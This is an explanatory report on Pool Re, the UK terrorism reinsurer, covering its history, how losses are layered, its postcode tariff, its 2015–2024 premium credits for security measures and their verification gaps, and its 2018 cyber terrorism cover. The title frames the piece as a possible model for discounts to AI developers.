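# Pool Re's premium discounts for security measures, and whether they could work for AI developers

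## How Britain came to reinsure terrorism, and how cover was priced from 1993

Pool Reinsurance Company Limited (Pool Re) is the United Kingdom's terrorism reinsurer. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy to cover part of the claims they may have to pay. Pool Re's reinsurance covers commercial property in England, Wales and Scotland against terrorism, along with the income a business loses when it cannot trade. More than 100 insurers, called members, own Pool Re and buy reinsurance from it. Members sell terrorism cover to policyholders, who are businesses and property owners. HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, has promised to lend without limit if an attack exhausts the scheme's own money. This promise is a public backstop, meaning a government commitment to meet losses beyond what private insurers and their funds can bear.

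From the mid-2010s, Pool Re charged less for properties whose owners could show good security. Whether a similar discount could work for AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, depends partly on how Pool Re's scheme divided losses and what determined a building's premium before any discount.

### Why insurers withdrew

Before 1993, ordinary commercial property policies in Britain covered terrorism at no extra charge, as Neil Hamilton, the junior minister who took the Pool Re scheme through the House of Commons, told MPs (Hansard, 1993). In April 1992 the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed St Mary Axe in the City of London, the capital's financial district. The bomb caused about £350m of damage, according to Business Insurance's *UK's Pool Re to slash rates* (1998).

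Large European reinsurers stopped covering terrorism on the British mainland. Insurers were unwilling to bear the risk alone, so in November 1992 they announced that they would stop covering it from 1 January 1993. Hamilton thought the reinsurers' withdrawal was typical of their market. Capacity was shrinking worldwide and British claims were getting worse, so reinsurers dropped the business they liked least.

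Higher prices did not solve the problem. *Pool Reinsurance Company Limited* (2004), a review of the scheme by the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's competition authority, explains why. Storms and industrial accidents happen without intent, so modellers can estimate how often they will happen and what they will cost. Terrorists choose their targets, which makes past losses a poor guide, and the largest losses fall where property values are most concentrated. The Office concluded that most insurers, on their own, would charge either prohibitive prices or prices low enough to bankrupt them. Many owners could not go without full cover because lenders and landlords insisted on it.

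The government designed its response in a few weeks. Michael Heseltine, the minister for trade and industry, set out the plan in a confidential minute to the Prime Minister, now held by the Public Record Office of Northern Ireland (PRONI, *Insurance Against Terrorist Attacks*, 1992). Insurers would pool their terrorism premiums and bear a first layer of losses, up to 10% of those premiums, and the government would reinsure losses the pool could not cover. Heseltine wanted about £500m of premium in the first full year, a figure he asked colleagues not to reveal. He expected property premiums to rise by 20% on average, and those for central London offices to rise up to fourfold.

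The insurers founded Pool Re in March 1993. A month later the IRA set off a larger bomb at Bishopsgate, a few hundred yards from the first. The Independent put the insured cost at about £700m, nearly half of which fell on insurers outside the pool. Parliament passed the Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act that year. Hansard (1993) records that the government signed its agreement with the company on 30 July, with cover running from 1 January. Pool Re's first annual report showed premiums of £222m, less than half of Heseltine's target. The target was based on everybody buying cover, but some owners had decided that the price was too high for their risk.

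Ministers meant the arrangement to be temporary. Hamilton told MPs that the government would withdraw once commercial reinsurers offered enough cover again. Private reinsurers have since returned with substantial cover, but as one layer of Pool Re's scheme.

### One loss, layer by layer

If a bomb wrecks a Manchester office block whose owner bought terrorism cover from a Pool Re member, the owner claims on its ordinary property policy and bears the same deductible, the first part of any loss, as it would after a fire. The Treasury must certify that the event was an "Act of Terrorism" before Pool Re owes the insurer anything. Under the procedure HM Treasury (2020) described, Pool Re asks for a certificate, the Treasury has 21 days to issue or refuse it, and a separate process settles disputes.

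The 1993 Act defines terrorism as acts by people acting for, or in connection with, an organisation that uses force or violence to overthrow or influence a government. In 2004 the Office of Fair Trading noted that insurers elsewhere had adopted wider definitions, some of which included lone attackers with a political, religious or ideological motive. Since insurers used those definitions to exclude losses, a policyholder could suffer a loss that its policy excluded and Pool Re did not cover. The Treasury's most recent certification was for a fire on 23 March 2026 that destroyed or damaged three ambulances at the Machzike Hadath synagogue in north London and damaged the building. Pool Re (2026) welcomed the decision because it helped show where the limits of cover lie.

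Once the Treasury has certified the event, the member pays the policyholder and recovers from Pool Re any loss above its retention, the amount a member must pay itself. Pool Re first uses a small part of its own investment fund. It then draws on £2.75bn of private reinsurance, which Reinsurance News reported 65 reinsurers had taken on for 36 months, and on a £100m catastrophe bond, whose investors lose money if losses reach an agreed level. After that it uses the bulk of the fund, and then the £2.37bn in premiums that it has paid the Treasury since 2001 and that the Treasury holds to its credit. Pool Re borrows only when all of these are exhausted.

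The table applies those layers, as they stood on 31 March 2026, to two imaginary attacks. In both, the damage falls on enough members to use up all their retentions.

| Layer, in order of payment | Size | Share of a £5bn loss | Share of a £15bn loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' retentions | £0.45bn | £0.45bn | £0.45bn |
| Pool Re's fund, first slice | £0.45bn | £0.45bn | £0.45bn |
| Catastrophe bond and private reinsurance | £2.85bn | £2.85bn | £2.85bn |
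| Rest of Pool Re's fund | £6.99bn | £1.25bn | £6.99bn |
| Premiums held by the Treasury | £2.37bn | none | £2.37bn |
| Treasury loan | no limit | none | £1.89bn |

A loss has to pass about £13.1bn before the Treasury lends anything. In October 2020 the Treasury put this threshold at up to £10bn. In 1993 government support began at much smaller losses. The insurer bore the first £100,000 under each section of a policy, the pool then paid from whatever premiums it had, members paid a levy of up to 10% of their premiums, and the government met the rest.

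Pool Re's *Our Unique Membership Scheme* likened the government's guarantee to a credit facility, because Pool Re would have to use later premiums to repay any money it drew. Taxpayers would therefore have to wait for repayment, and might not be repaid in full if too few businesses kept buying cover after a disaster. Pool Re also pays the government for the guarantee. The original charge was normally 10% of premiums, deferred until the fund reached £1bn. By 2020 it was half of all premiums plus a quarter of the year's profit.

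Most of Pool Re's main figures barely changed in the latest year. Its fund was £7.3bn at March 2025, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–2025* (2025), and £7.4bn a year later. At both dates it reinsured £2.3tn of property and business income and had £2.75bn of private reinsurance. Both years' reports gave total claims of £634m for 13 certified events since 1993, apparently excluding the synagogue fire. Those claims come to £1.68bn in March 2025 prices. The Treasury guarantee has never paid out.

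According to Pool Re, insurers' retentions rose from £275m to £452m in April 2025, and to £536m in April 2026. Part of the first rise may come from a change in how retentions are measured. The old scheme set a limit for each event and a higher one for the year (£250m and £410m in 2020), but the new scheme sets only yearly limits.

### Why members must pass on everything

A member that insures a commercial property in Great Britain must offer terrorism cover to any policyholder who asks, wherever the building is, and Pool Re must accept the risk on standard terms. An insurer in that position is open to adverse selection, in which those most likely to claim tend to be the keenest to buy.

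Suppose two buildings each pay £4,000 a year, and the expected loss is £2,000 a year on one and £6,000 on the other. Pool Re breaks even on the pair. If the member insurer keeps the safer building on its own books and passes on only the riskier one, Pool Re receives £4,000 against an expected loss of £6,000. It then has to raise its rate, which gives members a reason to keep out more of their safer buildings. If this continues, Pool Re and the Treasury behind it are left with the worst risks in the country.

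Two rules are meant to prevent adverse selection. Under the "cede all business" rule, members must reinsure all their eligible terrorism business with Pool Re. Under the "all or nothing" rule, a policyholder who wants terrorism cover from a member must buy it for every property it insures with members, so a retailer cannot cover its Oxford Street shop and leave out its warehouses. The Office of Fair Trading found in 2004 that both rules appreciably restricted competition. It exempted them anyway, because a reinsurer that has to accept every risk needs protection from selection, and because the Treasury might not have backed the pool without them.

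The rules bind only members, which was a weakness in the 1990s because specialist underwriters outside the pool undercut its prices and sold cover for single buildings, which members could not do. Business Insurance reported that these rivals wrote about £50m of premium in 1997. One of them suspected that Pool Re's large price cut the following year was an attempt to win back business. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, reinsurers withdrew from terrorism cover again, and most of the insurers who had been selling it outside Pool Re joined the pool.

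### A price list by postcode

Until March 2025, members paid Pool Re according to a tariff, a fixed price list. Pool Re multiplied the sum insured on a property by the rate for the property's zone, which depended on its postcode. *Potential to re-integrate terrorism as a standard peril in SME insurance products* (Pool Re, 2025) describes zones running from A, where Pool Re judged the risk greatest, to D. Business interruption, the income lost while a firm cannot trade, had a single rate across the country, according to Pool Re's *Members Note*, a briefing on the scheme's replacement.

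Hamilton gave MPs the first prices in May 1993. Terrorism cover for a city-centre office block insured for £10m would typically cost £8,000 a year, and £12,000 at most, which is 0.08% to 0.12% of the insured value. Cover for the same block outside a city centre would cost £1,600. In January, an MP had asked whether the rates discriminated against businesses outside the eight main urban areas, and Hamilton had replied that premiums had to follow perceived risk (Hansard, 1993).

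After Bishopsgate the government insisted on sharp premium increases, and premiums fell again as the bombing subsided. For 1995 policyholders paid 60% of the premium at the start of the year, and the government waived the other 40% if total losses reported to Pool Re stayed under £50m (Hansard, 1994). For 1996 ministers added a 20% discount (Hansard, 1995) and raised the threshold to £75m. The IRA then bombed South Quay in London and the centre of Manchester, and Pool Re called in the unpaid 40%. After two quiet years, the Treasury minister Patricia Hewitt agreed to an 85% discount for 1999, provided there were no significant new claims (Hansard, 1998).

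Under the resulting rates, published in Business Insurance, Pool Re charged 0.015% of the property's value in central London and in a second zone made up of inner London and the business districts of certain large towns. It charged 0.003% in the other two zones, one covering most of the rest of England and the other covering Devon, Cornwall, Wales and Scotland. Cover for the £10m block in a city centre, which had cost at least £8,000 in 1993, now cost £1,500, and cover for its counterpart in a small town cost £300.

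Members could charge their own customers what they liked. They usually passed on the tariff with a small loading for their retention, so owners paid close to the tariff price, according to Willis Towers Watson's *Pool Re broadens its reach* (2018), a broker's note to clients. Pool Re (2022) acknowledged that the tariff was still very similar in form to that of 1993, though the rates had come to reflect risk somewhat more. In October 2022 Pool Re cut prices by about 20% outside central London and by more than 30% in many non-urban areas, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The tariff ended in April 2025, when Pool Re moved to portfolio pricing, which sets one annual price for all the terrorism risk that a member passes on.

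### Two neighbours, one rate

At the end of 1998, Pool Re would have charged £7,500 each for two office blocks on the same City street, both insured for £50m, even if one had vehicle barriers, blast-resistant glazing and guards checking deliveries while the other had an open public car park underneath. It calculated the price from only the postcode and the sum insured. Later price lists made allowances for such things as large deductibles and assets like pipelines and runways, but these depended on what the owner insured and on what terms, not on security.

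This is a textbook setting for moral hazard, the tendency of an insured party to take less care because someone else will bear the loss. Insurers usually limit it by leaving part of the loss with the customer or by charging careful customers less. Under the tariff, an owner who spent £100,000 on barriers got no discount on the premium, and much of the financial benefit went to the insurer and the pool.

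The member had little reason to intervene either. Its retention in the early years was only £100,000 for each section of a policy, and a building's security had no effect on what it paid Pool Re. A few weeks after the September 2001 attacks, when Congress was considering a federal scheme, Keating (2001) warned the US Senate that with cheap public reinsurance, insurers would compete by giving cover away and would have no incentive to help clients reduce their risks.

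The discounts of the 1990s depended on losses across the whole country. No single owner could do much to keep national claims under £50m, and an owner who did nothing got the same rebate as everyone else. The discounts were therefore a weak incentive at best, and their real function was to return money when the pool had collected more than it needed.

It is harder to judge how much harm any of this did. Even with insurance, owners had reasons to protect their buildings, beginning with the lives of the people inside. Heseltine's minute had also listed, as a feature of the scheme, that owners and tenants of major high-risk properties should bring their security up to best practice, though it did not link this to the price of cover. The police also protected buildings in the City, whether or not their owners took precautions, through the "Ring of Steel", a 1993 traffic plan that tightly controlled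 vehicles entering the area. *IRA bombings, effects heighten vigilance in UK* (Business Insurance, 1997) describes it as one of the most noticeable security measures of the time.

Pool Re had a decent argument for leaving security out of the price. The Office of Fair Trading noted that underwriters tend to charge far more for a risk they cannot measure than for a well-specified one, and it accepted the simple tariff as a uniform and objective way to avoid this problem. To reward barriers, Pool Re would have needed to estimate how much they reduced expected losses, with only a handful of attacks to learn from. An attacker who chooses targets may also pass over a well-defended block and hit the one next door, in which case the barrier protects its owner without reducing the pool's losses.

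By 2009 people in the insurance trade were nevertheless suggesting that the price or terms of cover could give firms an incentive to take precautions. Pantucci (2009), written for the Chartered Insurance Institute, the industry's professional body, argued that insurers could use terrorism cover in this way.

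## Discounts for security, 2015 to 2024

Insurers set up Pool Re in 1993, and it offered its first security discount, the loss mitigation credit, in 2015. The credit took 2.5% off the terrorism premium for sites that were working with the police on their protection. Messenger (2015) reported the plan on 13 May in *Pool Re introduces reduced premium incentive*. On 15 June the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC, 2015) announced that businesses could apply from October, under an arrangement that the police, the Home Office and the Treasury had agreed with Pool Re.

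### A credit for working with the police

The sites were part of Crowded Places, a government programme to protect places where the public gathers, such as shopping centres, stadiums, cinemas and pubs. The National Counter Terrorism Security Office (NaCTSO), a police unit, ran the programme with about 170 specialists in local forces, who advised owners on how to detect or deter an attack and limit the harm if one happened. Insurance Post's *Pool Re to encourage non-members to offer mitigation credit* mentioned 800 businesses in connection with the October start.

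To qualify, a site had to take an active part in the programme. Participants reviewed their security with an assessment tool called Protective Security Improvement Activity (PSIA), which NaCTSO had introduced in 2014, and worked on the weaknesses they found. The police said the tool made the process consistent and auditable, and that its introduction had made the credit possible. The police also confirmed that sites qualified, so neither Pool Re nor the insurer had to inspect anything. Chief Inspector Paul Howell, who briefed insurers on the day of the announcement, had led the work on verifying and applying the credit.

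The announcement set no qualifying score and listed no compulsory measures. It first described the credit as being for businesses that "make improvements", but then offered it to companies "actively engaged" in the programme. Intelligent Insurer similarly described a reduction that members could consider for owners "engaging with" the police unit. On that wording, a shopping centre that had agreed with its adviser to install bollards the following year could qualify before installing them.

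Rewarding measured results would have been close to impossible. If each of 800 sites had a one in 10,000 chance of being attacked in any year, there would be, on average, one attack every 12 or 13 years across the whole group. Security measures that halved the risk would reduce this to one every 25 years. Over 25 years, effective measures would therefore mean an average of one attack instead of two, a difference that luck alone could easily produce.

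Pool Re also could not easily have set a separate discount for each measure, such as bollards or blast-resistant glass. According to Pool Re's *Protecting the future* (2022), a consultation paper for members, the company had no terrorism model before 2015 and changed its rates without one. The police already had advisers, a standard assessment and a set of participating sites, so participation was the easiest thing to reward.

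The measures the police encouraged did not closely match the losses Pool Re covered. Crowded Places was mainly about saving lives, but Pool Re does not cover injuries (Pool Re, 2024). Until 2019 it also paid for lost trade only where an attack had physically damaged property. If trained staff get everyone out of a cinema before a bomb explodes, they may save hundreds of people, but the insurer's bill for the building is the same. It was reasonable for the Home Office to want a discount that helped save lives, but this gave a reinsurer less reason to expect lower claims.

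Many of the first recipients were probably getting a discount for something they already did. When the police announced the discount, their advisers were already working with owners at hundreds of sites, without any reduction in premiums. The announcement contained no evidence that the programme had reduced losses, although Mark Rowley, then the national police lead for counter-terrorism, called the lower insurance costs a testament to its effect. The discount may still have helped to keep sites in the programme, and it gave security managers a saving to show their finance directors.

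Owners who bought their terrorism cover outside the pool got nothing from the arrangement. Insurance Post reported that Pool Re hoped to persuade non-member insurers to offer the same 2.5%.

### A questionnaire for large owners

The police programme suited crowded places such as stadiums and shopping centres, but owners of warehouses or offices had no obvious way into it. In February 2018 Pool Re launched the Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool (VSAT), an online questionnaire that policyholders could complete without a police adviser. The first premium credits applied to cover due from 1 April that year.

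Pool Re developed VSAT with ARL Partners, a London security and risk management firm. Insurance Journal reported at the launch that Secured by Design, the police's approval scheme, had accredited the tool. The accreditation covered the questionnaire, not the accuracy of companies' answers. Pool Re said the discount was for policyholders who put "proven and effective" measures in place, but policyholders themselves reported which measures they had.

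Only large owners could earn the credit this way. According to youTalk-insurance's *Pool Re video introducing their Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool*, which dates from when the credit was 7.5%, a policyholder needed a portfolio that was not mainly homes and had a declared property value of at least £50m. The rules seem to have tightened slightly, since in 2018 Willis Towers Watson described an exclusion only for portfolios made up entirely of private homes. The £50m was a total, so a chain of 100 shops worth £500,000 each could qualify.

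This left a gap in the middle of the market. In January 2020 Pool Re extended its special terms for small and medium-sized businesses to firms with assets of up to £5m. These terms included business interruption cover at no extra cost. A company with £20m of property was too big for them and too small for the VSAT credit. It could earn a security discount only through the police programme, for which the 2015 announcement gave no minimum size.

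According to a Pool Re guide, a policyholder that had confirmed it was eligible gathered the information it needed, created an assessment online and appointed a risk assessor. The guide lists no qualifications for the assessor and does not require an outsider, so a company could appoint one of its own employees.

The assessor then answered multiple-choice questions in five categories, with between 10 and 35 questions in each. A full set therefore had between 50 and 175 questions. (One line of the guide refers to six categories, but the list has five.) The categories were:

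- physical security, which would include such things as barriers, locks and cameras
- personnel security, meaning protection against harm from a company's own staff and contractors
- good housekeeping, such as keeping a site tidy enough for a suspicious bag to stand out
- risk management and emergency procedures
- IT infrastructure and information security, which had a bearing on claims because Pool Re began covering some physical damage from cyber attacks in April 2018

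Software scored the answers against government advice, recognised standards and the views of security professionals, and produced a report immediately. According to Willis Towers Watson, the 2018 version rated each question red, amber or green. The later guide describes a colour for each category, along with recommendations. Policyholders could then have a free call or a one-hour online workshop with Pool Re's risk specialists.

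If the results reached Pool Re's minimum standard, the policyholder received a certificate and sent it to its insurer or broker to claim the credit. The credit lasted for three years, or three annual renewals. Pool Re encouraged policyholders to use the tool again during that time to track their progress, but its guide does not mention a compulsory reassessment.

Pool Re promised to keep policyholders' answers confidential and not to penalise anyone who missed the standard. A policyholder that missed it could carry out the recommendations, answer the relevant question sets again and apply for the discount once it had passed.

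Pool Re's web page *Vulnerability self-assessment tool* includes endorsements from two users of the tool (VSAT). Next, the clothing retailer, said it had combined data from several sites and found where its security was good and where it needed work. JLL, a property services firm, said it had used VSAT to assess the portfolio of one of its largest landlord clients, which then obtained the discount. Pool Re chose these testimonials to promote the tool, so they are weak evidence of how users in general found it. Both companies describe a better understanding of security, but neither mentions a specific change to a building.

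### The pass mark, the choice of sites and the checks

Pool Re's guide and web page refer to "criteria" and a "minimum standard" but do not give a pass mark. They also do not specify whether one red category was enough to fail, or whether a high score for physical security could make up for a poor emergency plan. The Underwriting Manual, which members had to follow when they calculated what they owed Pool Re, may have contained more detail.

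There is some evidence that the standard was demanding. In *POOL Re*, a City Security Magazine article from about 2024, Pool Re risk consultant Matt Telfer-Maleary wrote that the credit depended on a low risk rating, which typically only larger organisations with sophisticated measures could achieve. He was describing Pool Re's own product and gave no pass rate.

There is a reasonable case for keeping a pass mark private, because some applicants who know they need 70% will stop there, and some will choose their answers to reach it. The case is weaker when applicants can retake the questions without penalty, because they can find the pass mark by trial and error.

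The public descriptions are also vague about large portfolios. The guide's instruction to complete "all the assessments required" suggests that some policyholders needed more than one, but the guide has no rule for how many sites to assess or which ones. The choice could easily decide the result, because a chain that assessed its newest flagship stores would probably score better than one that chose shops at random, and much better than one that started with its oldest. Sims reported in *Pool Re launches TERRA by Pool Re for terrorism resilience assessment* that in TERRA, the assessment Pool Re launched in 2026, software selects the sites according to the terrorism threat they face.

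Neither the guide nor the web page mentions any outside check on VSAT answers, such as visits, requests for documents or photographs, or audits of a sample of certificates. The workshop was optional and was meant for discussing the results and how to improve them.

Pool Re required members to comply with the Underwriting Manual as a condition of their cover. Members had to correct any premium error of more than £250, and to report any shortfall of £5,000 or more so that Pool Re could investigate. When the credit was 10%, a credit granted by mistake would have caused a £5,000 shortfall only if the undiscounted premium was at least £50,000. The rules were also about the member's calculations, and a member that took 10% off after seeing a genuine certificate had presumably calculated the premium correctly, even if the policyholder's answers were wrong.

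### From 2.5% to 10%

Pool Re raised the credit three times in seven years, by the same amount each time.

| Date | Credit | How a policyholder could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 2.5% | Crowded Places |
| April 2018 | 5% | Crowded Places or VSAT |
| Announced January 2020 | 7.5% | Crowded Places or VSAT |
| October 2022 | 10% | Crowded Places or VSAT |

Both routes earned the same credit after 2018. Airmic's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2021), a guide from the UK risk managers' association, put each at 7.5%. Telfer-Maleary put both at 10% in about 2024, after the police had renamed the PSIA programme SASS. He also wrote that both routes now depended on a low risk rating. If so, the police route's terms had changed, since active participation was originally enough.

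The four rates look more like rounded policy choices than the output of a model. When Pool Re announced the 2020 increase, it predicted that the higher credit would improve resilience among users and eventually across the economy, according to Insurance Journal. The announcements of the increases included no estimate of how much qualifying security reduced expected losses. Pool Re had better modelling by then, and said its modelling had made the general price cuts of 2020 and 2022 possible.

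Because of those price cuts, raising the credit rate by a third also gave many owners almost nothing extra in pounds. Before October 2022, a property with a tariff premium of £100 earned a credit of £7.50. Outside central London the tariff then fell by about 20%, so the same property had a premium of about £80 and earned about £8. Where the tariff fell by 30%, the credit dropped to £7.

Policyholders could not combine security credits, so a shopping centre that took part in Crowded Places and also passed VSAT in 2018 received 5% rather than 10%. They also could not claim a credit on individual assets that already had another discount. Under the 2018 rules, for example, an airport operator paid 80% less than the normal rate on its runways and could not take another 5% off them, though it could presumably claim the credit on its terminal.

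In 2018 a policyholder that agreed to bear at least the first £1m of a loss received a 6% discount, slightly more than the 5% for good security. A deductible is much easier to price than a vehicle barrier, because the reinsurer knows that it will not have to pay the deductible part of any claim.

Loss limits, which cap the amount an insurer pays at one location, have the same advantage. In 2018 they could earn a discount of 3% to 10%, with more available in some cases, and Airmic cited a large infrastructure owner whose loss limit had earned 30%. Pool Re replaced the tariff in April 2025, and its new scheme guide lists discounts only for loss limits, omitting the security credit. The discounts range from 3% to 10%, depending on how far the limit falls below the full insured value.

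The percentages in the table were discounts on what the member paid Pool Re, although Pool Re often described them in its publicity as discounts on the policyholder's premium. The member did not have to pass on the saving.

### One retailer's application

Suppose a clothing chain, Ferriby, has 60 shops and two warehouses with a declared value of £140m. Its insurer is a Pool Re member, and its policy renews in January 2023. Ferriby buys terrorism cover for all 62 properties, as the "all or nothing" rule requires. Its portfolio is over £50m and contains no homes, so it is eligible for VSAT.

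Ferriby appoints its head of security as the assessor. She chooses to assess both warehouses, the Oxford Street flagship and seven other shops. If each needs a full set of questions, she has between 500 and 1,750 to answer. She can easily answer some from head office, such as whether the company has an emergency plan. For others she has to rely on shop managers, who may not know whether the lock on a delivery gate works, or may not want to admit that it doesn't.

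The report is green for physical security, housekeeping and IT, amber for personnel security and red for emergency procedures. Suppose this is below Pool Re's standard. Ferriby gets no certificate, but its premium does not go up and its results stay confidential. Over the next six weeks the head of security rewrites the emergency plan, runs evacuation drills and starts checking the backgrounds of agency staff. She then answers the questions on personnel security and emergency procedures again, and Ferriby passes.

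The broker sends the certificate to the insurer. Suppose Pool Re's tariff premium for the whole portfolio is £50,000, and the insurer adds £5,000 to cover the losses it would bear itself. Ferriby would have paid £55,000 without the credit. The credit cuts the tariff premium by 10%, to £45,000. If the insurer passes on the whole saving, Ferriby pays £50,000, about 9% less. The insurer could also pass on half of the saving, or none. The flagship shop also works with a police adviser through Crowded Places, but that earns Ferriby no second credit.

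A year later, a new finance director cancels the overnight guards at both warehouses. The certificate is valid for two more renewals. Pool Re's public descriptions don't mention any requirement for Ferriby to report the change or repeat the assessment, so the credit may continue even though the answers it was based on are no longer true.

### Self-assessment against inspection

One argument for a questionnaire is that replacing it with visits would take many people. The 170 or so police advisers also had to cover hazardous sites and critical infrastructure. If an adviser spent a day at each of Ferriby's 60 shops and half a day writing up each visit, the chain would take 90 working days, or about two-fifths of a working year. VSAT could assess any number of companies at little extra cost to Pool Re, and it gave each one a list of improvements straight away.

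A confidential questionnaire with no penalty, such as VSAT, may also draw more candid answers than an inspection, because a security manager who thinks an inspector could raise the premium has good reason to hide problems. Managers could use VSAT to find their company's weaknesses without that risk.

The credit weakened that advantage because Pool Re used the same answers to decide who got a discount. Once Ferriby knew that its emergency procedures had rated red, it could run the drills or falsely report that it had. A false report would have saved staff time, and the tool appears to have had no way to detect it.

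Outright lying was probably the smaller problem. The discount was modest, and a large company would risk embarrassment, or worse, if an attack exposed false answers. The Insurance Act 2015 adds some deterrence by requiring a business to present its risk fairly to its insurer. If a careless misstatement lowered the premium, the insurer can reduce a claim in proportion, so a company that paid 90% of the proper premium could recover only 90% of its loss. If the misstatement was deliberate, the insurer can refuse to pay at all. It is unclear how far these rules applied to VSAT, because the policyholder sent its insurer a certificate, while its answers went to Pool Re in confidence.

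Honest overconfidence is harder to deter. A company may have a written rule that staff challenge anyone without a pass, and its assessor may truthfully report the rule without knowing that nobody follows it. Someone could discover this within minutes by walking in through the loading bay without a pass.

Inspectors are good at finding broken cameras and open gates, but they cannot see whether a company vetted its cleaners or would cope well with an emergency. Such questions made up a large part of VSAT. Records can answer some of them, and checking records is cheaper than visiting sites. In his article, Telfer-Maleary advised businesses to keep training records with proof that their staff were competent. Pool Re could have asked applicants to upload such records before it issued a certificate.

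The police route also involved self-assessment. The police described the PSIA as a tool that companies could use to review their own security, with an adviser available to help. Its advantage over VSAT was that a trained outsider had some contact with the site and could question an implausible answer.

Because these discounts were small, Pool Re had a financial reason not to inspect. Ferriby's credit was worth £5,000 a year, or £15,000 over three years. If one certificate in five was undeserved, Pool Re would lose an average of £3,000 per certificate issued to companies of Ferriby's size, while visiting ten shops at £500 each would cost £5,000. On those assumptions, inspection would pay for itself only for policyholders with tariff premiums above about £83,000.

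That calculation covers only the money given away in discounts. The credit was meant to make buildings safer, but a wrong certificate can have the opposite effect. Ferriby's board may decide not to spend more on security because Pool Re has certified it, and its insurer may be reassured by the same certificate. Telfer-Maleary wrote that Pool Re awarded the credit because a low risk rating gave it and the insurer assurance. If nobody checked the answers, that assurance depended mainly on how well the policyholder knew its own sites and how frankly it described them.

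Random checks would have been a cheaper compromise than inspecting everyone. Suppose Ferriby had answered for all 60 of its shops and was wrong about ten of them. An inspector who visited five shops at random would have a 61% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and one who visited ten shops would have an 86% chance. Pool Re could have visited a small share of certificate holders each year and withdrawn the credit when it found serious errors. Every applicant would then have had a reason to check its shops before answering, even though most would never have been inspected.

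Such visits would also have shown how reliable self-assessment was. Both routes carried the same credit after 2018, so police advisers could have assessed a sample of VSAT certificate holders and compared their findings with the companies' own answers. Pool Re's public material on the credit contains no such comparison.

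## Cyber terrorism cover and the cyber part of the assessment, from 2018

On 1 April 2018, the day the first VSAT credits took effect, Pool Re also began to cover physical damage that terrorists cause by tampering with computers from a distance. It called this "remote digital interference". A company's cyber security affected its premium only through VSAT, in which IT was one of five categories.

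### The gap that Pool Re closed

At first Pool Re covered only fire and explosion. In 2002 it extended the cover to almost every kind of physical damage, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, but added an exclusion for cyber attacks. Julian Enoizi, then Pool Re's chief executive, told Intelligent Insurer (2017) that such exclusions were common after the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. The exclusion meant that Pool Re would not pay if terrorists burned down a warehouse by hacking its heating controls, though it would pay if they used a bomb.

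Pool Re announced the change in November 2017, with the Treasury's consent. Insurance Journal's *Pool Re to Include Physical Damage from Cyber Terrorism, Effective April 2018* (2017) reported that everyone who bought terrorism cover from a member would get the extension as standard. Willis Towers Watson told clients that members would pay Pool Re nothing extra for it. *Pool Re includes cyber terrorism in increased retro cover*, a 2018 report by Intelligent Insurer, said that Pool Re's renewed private reinsurance provided £2.1bn of cover from 47 reinsurers and now included cyber terrorism.

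Suppose attackers working for a terrorist group hack the system that controls cooling and fire protection in a Leeds office block. They disable the sprinklers and shut down the cooling in a room full of electrical equipment, which overheats and starts a fire. The fire causes £8m of damage and costs the owner £2m in rent. The cover applies wherever the attackers are, as long as the damaged property is in Great Britain. If the Treasury certifies the attack as terrorism, the owner's insurer pays the £10m, less any deductible, and recovers from Pool Re the amount above its retention. Since April 2025, cyber and similar attacks have had a separate retention.

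Small changes to the story would put the loss outside the cover.

| What happens instead | Does Pool Re's cover apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The servers overheat and fail, but nothing catches fire | Probably not | Computer equipment has cover for fire and similar causes, but not for accidental damage |
| The cooling stays off for a week and the tenants go home | No | There is no physical damage |
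| The attackers wipe the tenants' files | No | Data is not tangible property |
| The fire closes the street, and an insured café next door loses trade | Yes, if the café's policy covers loss of access | The damage is within a mile of the café |
| Hackers sponsored by a foreign state start the fire | No | The cover excludes state-sponsored attacks |
| Criminals start the fire to extort money | No | The attack is outside the legal definition of terrorism |

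The *Terrorism Insurance Guide*, which the British Insurance Brokers' Association wrote with Pool Re in 2019, describes some of these limits. That year Pool Re began covering trade lost without physical damage, but it excluded losses caused by remote digital interference. The Pool Re scheme guide that took effect in April 2025 keeps that exclusion. Companies that want cover for stolen data or a long shutdown need specialist cyber policies from private insurers.

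Using the table also depends on knowing who the attackers were. An attack on Ukrainian power companies in December 2015 cut off electricity to 225,000 customers, and almost two years later investigators had still not settled who was responsible. The Treasury's 21 days to certify an event could be far too short, and an owner whose building burned down could face a long argument about whether terrorists, criminals or a foreign state were responsible.

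### The research behind the extension

Pool Re based the extension on a study it commissioned from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In that study, *Cyber Terrorism*, Evan, Leverett and colleagues (2017) drew up 40 scenarios with help from terrorism and cyber security experts. The scenarios covered ten kinds of property that Pool Re reinsured. The researchers scored each one on several scales, including deaths, physical damage and plausibility.

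Ordinary commercial property produced the most scenarios. In these, attackers would turn a building's own evacuation, safety or ventilation systems against it, much as in the Leeds example. Evan and colleagues noted that many buildings may have the same fire alarm or sprinkler system, so an attack that worked on one might work on others. This is awkward for a reinsurer that priced by postcode, because a flaw in a popular sprinkler controller could start fires in Leeds, Cardiff and Aberdeen on the same night, whereas a lorry bomb damages one district.

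The four worst scenarios involved a chemical reactor, the railways, an aeroplane and ordnance. All four scored 10 out of 10 for physical damage, meaning billions of pounds of damage. The reactor attack also scored 10 for deaths and 9 for plausibility, while the other three scored between 5 and 7 for plausibility. Most of the 40 scenarios scored low for both deaths and damage.

The plausibility scores combined how feasible an attack was with how attractive it would be to terrorists, and were not probabilities. Although the reactor attack scored 9, the study's main conclusion was that the relevant terrorist groups were unlikely to cause severe physical damage by digital means before 2020. These groups mostly wanted to kill large numbers of people, and bombs, knives and vehicles were a cheaper way to do it. Destroying industrial equipment remotely also requires hacking skill and engineering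 knowledge of the equipment.

The Stuxnet worm, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, had already destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Terrorists were not known to have caused such damage when *Assessing Approaches to Cyber Terrorism* (Evan, 2018) reviewed the threat two months after Pool Re's announcement.

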